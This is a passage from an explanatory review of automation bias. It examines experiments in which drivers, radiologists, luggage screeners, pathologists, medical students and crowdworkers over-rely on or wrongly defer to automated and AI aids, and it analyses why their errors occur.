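The track experiments show that drivers can look at an obstacle, with their hands on the wheel and after explicit training, and still hit it. The results can't be used to estimate how often this happens on ordinary roads, because the drivers worked for the company that made the car, knew they were in a study, and faced no other traffic. Some who crashed said, correctly, that it was a controlled test and that hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't have been dangerous.

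Two researchers also sat in the car, one as a backup safety driver. Some participants may have expected somebody to prevent a crash, even if they weren't sure the car would. That is still an expectation about who will act, but a much more reasonable one than a lone driver could have on a motorway.

The real rate could be lower than 28% because a real obstacle is frightening, or higher because owners have driven for months without incident and may never have learned the car's limitations. Crash investigations alone can't settle this because they leave out drivers who trusted the car, saw the obstacle and steered around it in time.

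## Medical and security images: errors when readers use computer marks

Drivers on the test track faced one obstacle in the middle of an otherwise empty lane, whereas someone who reads medical X-rays has to look for a small abnormality that may not be there, among harmless shapes that look much like it. Computer-aided detection tools mark suspicious areas of the image. In breast screening, for example, a reader looks at a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), with or without such marks, and decides whether to recall her for more tests.

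Computer marks can lead a reader to miss an unmarked cancer in two ways. The reader might search the unmarked parts of the image less thoroughly and never see it. Or the reader might see a faint shadow, notice that the tool hasn't marked it, and decide that it is harmless. The woman isn't recalled in either case, so the recall decision alone can't show which error occurred. There is also no equivalent of the click log from the life-support simulation, because the whole image is visible from the start.

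### Three kinds of miss

Researchers who track radiologists' eyes sort misses into three kinds. The radiologist may never look at the abnormality, may look at it without recognising it, or may notice it but dismiss it as harmless. These parallel the three routes to a commission error. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* calls the first two kinds perceptual errors and distinguishes them from cognitive errors, in which someone reasons wrongly about what they have seen. It attributes most errors on chest images to the way radiologists inspect them, not to a lack of medical knowledge.

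To sort the misses, an experimenter draws a boundary around the abnormality, with a small margin. If the reader's gaze never enters this area, the abnormality counts as never looked at. If the gaze stays there for less than a set time, conventionally about a second, the abnormality counts as unrecognised. If the gaze stays longer, the experimenter assumes that the reader noticed something and dismissed it.

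The last step is the weakest, because an experienced radiologist can dismiss a familiar shadow in a fraction of a second, and a tired one can stare at a tumour without noticing it. Requiring readers to also record everything they notice helps, because a reader who circles an area and rates it harmless has certainly seen it.

Radiologists make all three kinds of error without any computer, so the experiments need a comparison with unaided reading.

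### Cancers that the tool left unmarked

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, made such a comparison using a detection tool that predated the current generation of AI. They chose images on which the tool had done badly. Of 30 cancers, it had marked 10 correctly, marked only the wrong part of the image in 11, and left nine unmarked. There were also 30 normal cases. Twenty British screening readers saw the images with the tool's marks, and 19 others saw them without. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

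| Type of case | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks | 46% | 21% |
| Normal, with marks | 87% | 92% |
| Normal, no marks | 88% | 94% |

Readers with the tool recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers. Some of these cancers were probably impossible to see, so Alberdi and colleagues had six experienced readers study the images again with the answers. Even excluding six cancers that they considered more or less invisible, the detection rate for unmarked cancers fell from 54% without the tool to 33% with it, and the rate for cancers with misplaced marks fell from 67% to 55%.

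The two groups consisted of different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they only thought of running the unaided group after seeing the first group's results. The top row of the table suggests that this may matter. Readers with the tool also did worse on cancers that it had marked correctly, though not significantly so, and a correct mark should hardly make a cancer harder to find. If that 9-point gap reflects a general difference between the groups, the missing marks account for less of the fall:

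unmarked cancers: (46 − 21) − (90 − 81) = 16 percentage points

misplaced marks: (66 − 53) − (90 − 81) = 4 percentage points

After this crude correction, the evidence on unmarked cancers looks reasonably strong and the evidence on misplaced marks rather weak. More of the aided group were qualified radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain its results.

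The bottom rows are just as informative. Readers with the tool were better at clearing normal cases, which suggests a higher response criterion. Applying the formulas from signal detection theory to the images without marks gives a rough idea of the change:

without the tool: d′ ≈ 1.1, c ≈ 0.6

with the tool: d′ ≈ 0.7, c ≈ 1.2

The criterion rose a lot and sensitivity fell somewhat. Readers may have seen mostly the same things but wanted more evidence before recalling anyone. A shortened search can produce the same pattern, because an area that nobody looks at can't cause a false alarm either. A change in criterion is therefore weaker evidence against inattention in a search task than it was in the earlier example of the inspector.

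Alberdi and colleagues consider both explanations likely. Readers may have cut their search short when they saw no marks, or they may have found an ambiguous sign and been reassured by the lack of a mark. The instructions are slight evidence for the second explanation, because the researchers had told readers to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the tool's output, so anyone who obeyed had already searched the image. However, readers who expect help may search less carefully, and nobody recorded whether these readers obeyed.

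The readers' expectations also contributed. All the aided readers had used the tool in an earlier trial, in which it missed about 30% of the cancers. In this study it missed two thirds, and the researchers did not tell the readers this. Only ten readers returned the final questionnaire, but five of them thought the marks were more useful than before because fewer were distracting. Relying on the tool would have been more reasonable in the earlier trial.

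### Noticing an area and judging it suspicious

That earlier trial provides a better comparison, because each of its 50 readers saw every case both with and without the tool. It found no significant effect on overall accuracy. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, re-examined the paper forms on which readers had marked each area they noticed and rated how suspicious it was. They found that the tool had helped with some areas and hindered with others, and that these effects had cancelled out, so the overall result does not show that readers ignored the marks.

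When the tool had not correctly marked a cancer, readers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to record the area and 3.7 points less likely to rate it as suspicious. These effects are far smaller than in the 2004 experiment. The fall in suspicion is no larger than the fall in recording, so readers don't seem to have kept recording the same areas but rated them lower. They may have failed to notice the areas, or they may have seen and dismissed them without recording them.

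False marks had a different effect. Readers were 12.3 percentage points more likely to record a harmless area if the tool had marked it, but only 4.9 points more likely to judge it suspicious. That is about two suspicious judgments for every five extra areas recorded. False marks drew readers' attention, but readers usually remained independent enough to reject them.

According to the forms, about 13.5% of the recalls for the less obvious cancers came from readers who had not identified the cancer and were worried about another part of the image. Studies that report only recall decisions would count these readers as having found the cancer, which is a good reason to be careful with them. These recalls were equally common with and without the tool, so they don't explain the tool's effects.

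### Where radiologists looked when the AI was wrong

More recent experiments have added eye tracking. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with a commercial AI system six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. (Sensitivity here has its medical meaning, the percentage of cancers that readers detect.)

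On these cancers, the readers also made slightly fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests in one place) with the AI, at 0.44 a second compared with 0.47 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers take this as a sign of "reduced search effort" that led to undetected lesions.

The 6% drop in the rate of fixations doesn't show that reduced looking caused most of the misses, though it may well have caused some. Readings without any AI marks took about 25 seconds, and over that time the drop amounts to less than one fixation. One fixation could matter if it would have landed on the cancer, but a rate for the whole image can't show whether it would have. The reported rates are also well below the three or so fixations a second that people usually make when looking at a picture, so the count must leave out much of the looking.

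Hall also reports that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This is puzzling, because readers had no way of knowing which suggestions were wrong. Perhaps the images an AI gets wrong differ from other images in ways that also affect how people look at them. The study included only six normal cases that the AI had correctly left unmarked, too few to show whether readers searched less whenever they saw no marks.

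A change in judgement would explain another result better. The AI wrongly marked 14 cases without cancer, and readers cleared more of these with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). They had become less willing to recall people, even in cases the AI had marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal case in which the AI placed marks with suspicion scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area in this case without the AI, but only two did with it. They may have found the low scores reassuring, which would mean that even a false mark can make a reader less suspicious. Everyone used the AI in the second round, so readers might also have recalled fewer people then for some unrelated reason.

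Readers can look at less of an image and still be more accurate overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading mammograms from 150 women. With AI, the radiologists spent more time on suspicious areas and looked at less of the rest of the breast, and their overall accuracy improved. They were probably focusing on the areas that most needed attention, though the same habit would be dangerous if the AI had missed a cancer.

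### One radiologist who agreed with almost everything

Marks can also make people search more. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. The researchers placed the boxes to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity (the percentage of healthy people it correctly clears), and told the radiologists these figures. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists' eyes reached it about a second sooner, but they then looked at it for longer and viewed about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. In total, they took almost five seconds longer per image.

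The averages hide a large difference between people. On the 12 X-rays with a nodule and no box, two of the radiologists did slightly better when boxes were in use, while the other's accuracy dropped from 67% to 17%. That radiologist's results for each type of image look like this:

| Type of X-ray | Correct without boxes | Correct with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule, correct box | 82% | 99% |
| Nodule, no box | 67% | 17% |
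| No nodule, no box | 65% | 98% |
| No nodule, false box | 58% | 17% |

This radiologist agreed with the boxes about 95% of the time and ended up with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82%, almost exactly the figures the researchers had given for the AI. The radiologist's unaided figures were 79% and 63%, so copying the boxes was a fairly good strategy on average.

Of the 12 nodules that the AI didn't mark, this radiologist found eight when reading without boxes but only two when reading with them. A naturally narrow search can't explain the drop, because the radiologist was much the quickest of the three and looked at the least of the lungs in both conditions. The main gaze analysis covered only nodules with correct boxes, so we don't know whether the radiologist stopped looking at the unmarked ones or looked at them and deferred to the AI. The radiologist probably did look inside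 the false boxes before accepting them, since a box shows exactly where to look. Those errors would then come from a failure of judgement or a very cursory look.

In another eye-tracking experiment, *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), an AI working alone outperformed the people who used it to read chest X-rays. These readers must have lost more by departing from the AI than they gained, so deferring more would have improved their results. Making readers more sceptical to prevent automation bias risks adding to the errors they make by wrongly departing from the AI.

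Most of these experiments also contain far more AI mistakes than a clinic would see. Suppose that an AI misses 10% of cancers, and that readers' sensitivity for those cancers falls by 32 points, as it did in the British experiment. That costs about three cancers in every 100. If the AI also raises sensitivity by 4 points for the other 90%, it gains nearly four:

loss: 0.10 × 32 = 3.2

gain: 0.90 × 4 = 3.6

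The figures for the AI's miss rate and its benefit are invented, but screening programmes do seem to benefit overall from AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a randomised trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people. He considers the evidence of harm from automation bias weaker because it comes from small or non-randomised studies.

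### Searching luggage through a small window

Luggage screeners also search cluttered X-rays, and an experimenter can measure how they search without an eye tracker by covering most of the image. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices, aged 22 to 40, a small window that they moved over each bag with a mouse. Participants saw the whole bag for a fifth of a second, then everything outside the window turned grey. They had either 5 or 10 seconds to decide whether the bag contained a gun or knife.

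For half of the bags, an automated aid rated each bag as a whole, green for safe or red for dangerous. It was right 85% of the time. Nearly all its mistakes were false alarms, and it missed only two weapons in the 120 bags each person saw with its help.

With the aid, people uncovered less of the weapon-free bags before they stopped searching, which seems to fit the inattention account. Yet they found about 90% of the weapons with or without the aid, so the shorter search didn't measurably reduce detection. Their accuracy on safe bags did fall, from roughly 87% to 83%. They were reporting weapons that weren't there, presumably because the aid had indicated one.

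People searched less with the aid, but their extra errors were not the kind that less searching should cause. Signal detection measures are consistent with this, since the aid made people more willing to report a weapon but did not detectably change how well they could tell dangerous bags from safe ones. The aid missed only two weapons per person, so the experiment could hardly reveal the danger of trusting a green light.

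Time pressure reduced accuracy from 90% to 84%, mostly because people missed more weapons. It did not make them rely more on the aid. Rieger and colleagues point out that people were slightly more accurate without the aid than with it, so relying on it when rushed would not have helped them much.

The experiment also shows how expectation and attention can work together. In each half, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. People found weapons there faster and after uncovering less of the bag, and those with only 5 seconds were also nearly 5 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was there. A hurried screener may miss a knife in an unusual corner because they didn't look there, but they didn't look because they expected knives to be elsewhere, so it would be misleading to treat inattention and expectation as rival explanations.

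### Advice that gives an answer

A mark on an image shows the reader where to look, but an AI can also give an overall verdict, which the reader could adopt without looking anywhere in particular. In the best-known experiment on this, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category supposedly chosen by an AI. BI-RADS is the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Some of the suggested categories were deliberately wrong.

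Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggested category was right, but for only about 20% when it was wrong. The corresponding figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported that wrong advice could seriously impair radiologists "at every level of expertise".

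These falls look much worse than those caused by missing marks, but they reflect commission errors (adopting a wrong category) rather than omission errors (missing an unmarked cancer). A category doesn't direct the radiologist's search towards one area and away from another, so there is less reason to expect part of the image to go unexamined. The boundaries between neighbouring categories are also unclear, so a reader who would have hesitated between two might need only a small push to choose the wrong one. That counts as an error even if the patient would have received much the same care.

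The comparison is also between right and wrong advice, with no advice-free baseline. Some of the 80% must be due to right suggestions correcting people who would otherwise have been wrong, so the fall overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions. More experienced radiologists, who had better reason to trust their own opinion, resisted more, which suggests that radiologists were weighing the suggestion against their own opinion. But experts may also recognise more in a quick glance, so without gaze data we can't exclude a difference in how they looked at the images.

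A study from Milan comes closer to testing judgement separately from attention. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists who received deliberately wrong AI recommendations changed their decisions to follow them in about a third of cases. People who have reached a decision have already searched the image, so a later change is more likely to come from reconsidering what they saw than from failing to look.

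### Anchoring on a number

When the answer is a number, readers can follow advice partly. *Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives, so that a final estimate stays close to it. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in images of tissue were tumour cells. They first assessed 20 images by themselves, then assessed the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on display. Half of the images in each session had a time limit.

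One measure of how far people move towards advice is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI, and 1 means adopting its answer. The researchers used a related statistical model, in which the final estimate is a weighted average of the initial estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and more when time was short.

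*Stuck on Suggestions* calls this a moderate anchoring effect. It also cites earlier work according to which a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational for well-meant, independent advice, and most people give advice too little weight, around 0.3. By that standard, the pathologists gave the AI's estimates about the right weight, and their own estimates improved overall. Moving towards an AI's estimate can be right because the estimate is evidence, whereas the first number in classic demonstrations of anchoring is irrelevant, so any movement towards it is a mistake.

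The same goes for time pressure. It didn't make people abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. Someone who has had only a few seconds to examine the tissue has good reason to trust their own estimate less and the AI's more. Even if this is sensible, it leads to larger errors when the AI is badly wrong. More experienced experts, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

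The pathologists probably looked at the tissue and changed their judgement of it, since the whole image was in front of them and there was no hidden target to overlook. They could have examined the cells less carefully once they saw a number, but the experiment did not track their eye movements, so we can't tell. Checking an estimate properly would mean counting cells, and that difficulty may also have influenced them.

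In about 7% of the AI consultations, an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after bad advice. Some of these reversals might have happened without the advice. In the British mammography trial, Alberdi and colleagues found that readers changed their recall decision for the same case about 28% of the time between the readings with and without the tool, and could not rule out random variation as the reason. To find out how many of the pathologists' reversals the AI caused, researchers would need another group to estimate the same images twice without advice.

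## Prescriptions and data labels: when checking takes effort or is difficult

A doctor who doubts a warning about a medicine can look the medicine up, which is much easier than counting tumour cells to check an AI's estimate. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which participants could do this easier kind of check. They were 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree in Australia, and they prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient came with a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was clearly dangerous for that patient.

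For a third of the patients, the system correctly warned the student about the dangerous medicine. For another third, it gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and a false alert about a safe one, so the student could make both an omission error and a commission error. For the rest, the alerts were off, and the researchers told the students so. Every student worked under all three conditions and could look up any medicine in a standard drug reference. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to always double-check the alerts and to believe the reference if it contradicted one.

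| Alerts | Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Withheld the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

Without alerts, the students missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions. Students without an aid did much better in the earlier experiments. They missed only 3% of the events in the flight simulation, and 13 of 14 correctly diagnosed the fault in the life-support system. Many of the errors that students made with wrong alerts would therefore have happened anyway, so automation bias doesn't explain all 78%. It accounts for the extra 29 percentage points and for most of the safe medicines that students withheld.

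The students also had reason to trust the alerts too much, because they had heard that errors were occasional, when in fact the alerts were wrong for half of the patients who had them. Even so, across all the patients with alerts, right and wrong, the students missed slightly fewer dangerous medicines (44%) than they did without alerts (49%). However, they unnecessarily withheld the safe medicine from 36% of these patients, compared with 7% without alerts.

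### What the students looked up

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used the system's log to see which pages the students had opened. They left out the scenarios in which the researchers had interrupted the students, leaving two scenarios per student in each condition, or 240 in all.

Students working without the alert system opened the page about the dangerous medicine in 47% of scenarios, compared with 44% when the system correctly flagged it and 15% when the system failed to flag it. When the system wrongly flagged a safe medicine, they opened that medicine's page in 49% of scenarios. So students with alerts still checked, but they mostly checked the medicines the system had flagged, much as radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious areas and looked at less of the rest of the breast. Each alert also linked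 to the relevant page, which may have made the flagged medicine easier to check.

The researchers advised students to use the reference when the alerts were off, and this reminder could account for some of the difference between 47% and 15%. It seems unlikely to explain much of it, because the students had already heard that they should always double-check, and a similar prompt to verify had no detectable effect in Skitka's flight simulation.

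The table shows how errors varied depending on whether the student had opened the page that would have exposed the error. It counts scenarios rather than students, so the same student can appear twice in one row.

| Situation | Opened the page | Erred after opening it | Erred without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine, alerts off | 113 of 240 | 40 of 113 (35%) | 73 of 127 (57%) |
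| Dangerous medicine, no warning from the system | 37 of 240 | 17 of 37 (46%) | 168 of 203 (83%) |
| Safe medicine, false alert | 111 of 227 | 51 of 111 (46%) | 96 of 116 (83%) |

Students who opened the right page made fewer errors, as the inattention account predicts. Lyell and colleagues think it "very likely" that checking less caused the extra errors. But the students chose whether to open the page, so those who checked may also have known more about medicines.

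The table also allows a rough test of how much the drop in checking can explain. Suppose that the missing alerts had changed only how often students opened the page, and that the error rates with and without opening it had stayed as they were when the alerts were off:

expected errors: (37 × 0.354 + 203 × 0.575) / 240 ≈ 54%

The actual rate was 77%, compared with 47% when the alerts were off. On this calculation, opening fewer pages explains about 7 of the 30 extra percentage points. That estimate is probably too low, because students may open a page when they don't know the answer, so the students who stopped opening it could be the ones who most needed it. If all of them went on to miss the error, the drop in checking would explain about 20 points, leaving about 10 unexplained.

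Something the log doesn't record must have caused the remaining errors. When the alerts were off, students who didn't open the page still caught 43% of the dangerous medicines, presumably because they already knew about the danger or worked it out from the patient's history. When the alerts were on but no warning appeared, students who didn't open the page caught only 17%. They may have thought less about whether the medicine suited the patient, which would be a withdrawal of covert attention. They may also have had a doubt and taken the lack of a warning as reassurance, which would be discounting.

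Reading time followed a similar pattern. In scenarios where students opened at least one page of the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it when the alerts were off, 18% with correct alerts and 27% with wrong ones. Those who obeyed a false alert spent 24% of their time reading, compared with 30% for those who didn't. The difference is modest, and some of the extra reading may have resulted from catching the error, since a student who has found a contradiction has a good reason to keep reading.

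### Errors after opening the right page

People often made errors even after opening the right page, although a pharmacist had helped check beforehand that the pages contained clear and sufficient information.

Lyell and colleagues compare these cases to the life-support operators who looked without seeing. For the dangerous medicines, the top row of the table is a reason to be cautious about that comparison. When the alerts were off, students missed the danger in 35% of the scenarios in which they had opened the page. When the system gave no warning, they missed it in 46%, but with only 37 scenarios the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of these errors may have had nothing to do with automation. A drug reference contains a lot of text, and a student can read all of it without realising that one sentence applies to the patient.

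Students hardly ever withheld the safe medicine without a false alert, so the alert must have contributed to most of the 51 errors they made after opening the page that contradicted it. They might have glanced at the page without taking it in, or misread it, since a page about almost any medicine includes some warnings and someone who has just seen an alert will be looking for one. Or they might have understood the page and withheld the medicine to be safe. Skitka's students tended to side with whichever source recommended doing something, but in prescribing, the cautious choice is often to do nothing. The students in the prescribing study had instructions to believe the reference over the alert, though, so withholding the medicine to be safe would have meant disobeying those instructions.

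The reasons students typed when they overrode alerts show that some weighed the evidence. Many who rejected a false alert mentioned the reference, and one wrote that it listed no interaction between the medicines. Others rejected correct alerts because the patient took the medicine regularly or needed it for their condition. These students had clearly registered the warning and decided against it. The system asked for a reason only when a student overrode an alert, so students who obeyed one left no explanation. Asking everyone what was on the page, as the Berlin researchers did with their operators, would have helped sort the 51 errors by cause.

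### Bias without a second task

The students in this experiment had no time limit and no other task competing for their attention, yet wrong alerts led them to make many errors. In the engine-gauge experiments, by contrast, people with no other task detected nearly every fault.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, examined whether automation bias depends on competing tasks. They found 890 papers and kept 40, six of them from health care. The included studies involved people who could have done the task by hand and checked whether the automation was right. The bias appeared even in people with a single task, typically when they were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and when the aid's output was complicated to verify.

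Verification complexity is how much mental work it takes to check whether an aid is right. It depends largely on how many facts a person has to hold in mind and relate to one another. Cognitive load is the demand this work places on working memory.

Take two imaginary alerts. One warns that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and a line in the patient's record shows that they aren't. That single fact settles the matter. The other warns that a dose is too high. To check it, the doctor has to combine the patient's age, weight and kidney function with the effect of another medicine they are taking, and none of the four facts means much without the others. Suppose that the doctor gets any one fact right 95% of the time, and that the mistakes are independent:

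one fact: 0.95 = 95% correct

four facts: 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% correct

The chance of a wrong conclusion rises from 5% to 19%, even though the doctor was just as careful with each fact. The 19% doesn't account for the added difficulty of combining the facts, or of remembering the first while looking up the fourth.

Verification complexity could explain why a single task was harmless in one kind of experiment but not in another. A person can check an engine gauge at a glance, so they fail to do so only when they are busy with something else, whereas a diagnosis can be demanding enough by itself to cause errors. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the demands of simultaneous tasks also appear to add up. If so, the tracking and fuel tasks would cause errors for much the same reason as a complicated diagnosis.

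The review shows convincingly that competing tasks aren't necessary for the bias. Its evidence that complexity explains the bias is weaker. Lyell and Coiera compared different experiments, and diagnosis differs from monitoring in more than complexity. Someone making a diagnosis usually gets an answer they can adopt, whereas someone watching a gauge usually gets nothing until there is a fault. Few of the studies reported whether people made significantly more errors with the aid than without it. Without that comparison, errors caused by a task's difficulty can be mistaken for automation bias.

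Experiments that vary complexity directly have had mixed results. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a 2007 study by Bailey and Scerbo in which some people monitored gauges with the danger zones marked, while others monitored raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. People did worse with the more complex displays. Operators of the simulated life-support system also checked slightly less thoroughly when a fault took more work to verify.

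The prescribing experiment, however, found no such effect. Short scenarios had three medicines and three other facts about the patient, such as an allergy or a test result. Long scenarios had eight medicines and nine other facts. A student who wanted to be thorough would need to compare every medicine with every other medicine and with every fact:

short scenarios: 3 pairs of medicines + 3 × 3 = 12 comparisons

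long scenarios: 28 pairs of medicines + 8 × 9 = 100 comparisons

With wrong alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 79% of the short scenarios and 75% of the long ones. They obeyed false alerts in 69% and 64%, respectively. The researchers suggest the long scenarios may not have been much harder, since students without alerts did about equally badly on both. But the students found the long ones more demanding.

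A better explanation may be that the long scenarios required more checks without making each check more complex. A student who receives a false alert needs to read one page and compare it with the patient's history, however many other medicines are on the list. That could explain why commission errors didn't increase. It explains omission errors less well, because a student has to find the dangerous medicine among eight instead of three.

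### Is a heavy load a lack of attention?

A defender of the attentional theory could reply that load itself limits attention. People can attend to only so much at once, and a complicated diagnosis can use up their attention just as a second task can. On this view, Lyell and Coiera have identified another cause of inattention.

The reply is fair, but it changes the theory. The 2010 model describes people who direct their attention elsewhere because they rely on the aid. A doctor who concentrates hard on four facts and loses track of one hasn't directed attention elsewhere. If both count as inattention, the theory covers people who try too little as well as people who try as hard as they can, and it no longer predicts which remedy will work. A reminder or a reward might help people who aren't trying, but overloaded people need a simpler display.

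In a separate analysis, Lyell and colleagues found that students who made omission errors had experienced lower cognitive load than those who caught the dangerous medicine. If the students had been overloaded, the opposite would be expected. The result fits a withdrawal of effort, but finding an error also gives a person more to think about, so catching the error could have caused the higher load. Load did not differ for commission errors, which is another sign that the two kinds of error have different causes.

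The results from interrupting students support the same conclusion. While students were reading the drug reference, the system sometimes stopped them to make them calculate a dose, which required finding and remembering three facts. This should be very hard for anyone whose working memory is already full. When the alerts were wrong, 79% of students missed the dangerous medicine whether or not the system had interrupted them. However, the half-finished prescription stayed on the screen, so they could easily see where they had stopped. Giving students a second task to do while prescribing would be a stronger test.

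The cleanest experiment would vary the complexity of the check and the presence of the aid separately, without time pressure. If complex checks cause errors only because they are difficult, people should make about as many errors without the aid as with it. If the aid leads people to put in less effort, errors should be much more common with it, and paying people to be accurate should reduce them. The experimenter could also ask for each of the four facts before the conclusion. A person who gives all four correctly but still accepts the wrong dose has attended to the information and failed to combine it.

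Difficulty can also give people a good reason to rely on an aid, as time pressure did for the pathologists. In a shape-sorting experiment reported in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people were more likely to seek an automated aid's help when the task was difficult, and its advice influenced them more. This is a problem when the aid is also less reliable on difficult cases.

### Correcting labels suggested by an AI

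The prescribing experiment can't separate the effort of checking from the effort of acting on the result. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) varied the effort of acting separately, with a much larger sample. In the study, 2,784 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables. Above each was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the person marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves so that they could control the errors.

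A random half of the participants could disagree with the AI just by marking a statement as incorrect. The others also had to enter the right value, which made disagreeing more work than agreeing. This second group disagreed less often and accepted more of the wrong figures.

This may not mean that people let errors through to save effort, because those who had to enter a value also rejected fewer of the correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no worse, and in the simplest comparison it was slightly better, at 68% compared with 66%. In signal detection terms, the extra work raised their response criterion without making them noticeably worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. They would probably have become worse at this if they had stopped reading the tables, so they seem to have examined them about as well as the others did and wanted stronger grounds before disagreeing.

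Having to enter a value could also have prevented false corrections more directly. A person who thinks a figure is wrong has to look up the right one in the table, and may find that the AI's figure was correct. This requirement might therefore make people both more reluctant to disagree and more careful when they do.

The time people spent on each table doesn't suggest inattention either. They took about 55 seconds on average, whether they got the answer right or wrong and whether or not the AI's figure was correct. In the life-support simulation, by contrast, operators who caught a wrong diagnosis slowed down when they reached it. But time on a screen is a poor measure of attention for people working at home, who may have been doing something else.

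Half of the participants could also earn a bonus for accuracy, which had no meaningful effect. A bonus should help if people miss errors because they aren't trying. But this one was only 75 pence and went to the most accurate 10%, so it was worth about 7.5 pence to a typical participant, on top of the £1.95 that everyone received. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that people were already doing their best.

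The kind of error mattered far more than the bonus or the extra typing. People caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had apparently garbled a number, and about 77% of those in which it had used a number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only four of the seven tables that counted towards the score contained errors, so each percentage comes from very few tables. Still, the large contrast supports the idea that people missed many of these errors because they were difficult to detect.

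Some of that difficulty comes from lack of knowledge. In a table about the company BlackBerry, the AI's figure was correct, but people could recognise this only if they understood two different ways of accounting for emissions from electricity. Only 21% got it right, and automation bias can't explain why the rest rejected correct advice. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so we don't know how many of the accepted errors people would have made by themselves.

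### People who like AI

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues describe attitude as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors such as age and sex.

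The link between attitude and accuracy depends on how often the AI was wrong. It gave wrong figures for four of the seven tables that counted, so rejecting everything without looking would have scored 57%, and accepting everything would have scored 43%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same strategies would have scored 5% and 95%. Scepticism helped in this experiment partly because the AI was wrong so often. The results don't show that sceptics are better at judging an AI's output in general, or that an employer should choose them to do it.

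The researchers also didn't assign people their attitudes, and people who like AI may differ from those who don't in ways that the survey didn't cover, such as how much they know about its mistakes. We also can't tell from the result how attitude had its effect. An enthusiast might look at the table less carefully, or look just as carefully but give the AI the benefit of the doubt. The pattern of fewer corrections of both kinds fits the second explanation quite well, but the first would also produce it if people accept whatever they haven't properly checked.

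Surprisingly, early experience with the AI also made no difference. The first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all correct for the others, but the two groups did about equally well on the remaining seven tables. The life-support operators did learn from an early failure, but a red alarm went off when they had ordered the wrong repair, whereas a crowdworker who doesn't spot a wrong figure can't learn from it.

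### Explanations and having a stake in the answer

An AI system's explanation can make its output easier to check by directing people to the fact that matters, but it also gives them something else to evaluate. Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies of such systems that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited crowdworkers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that didn't find the bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and studies that did find it in similar conditions had much weaker evidence. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies could come from participants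 who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

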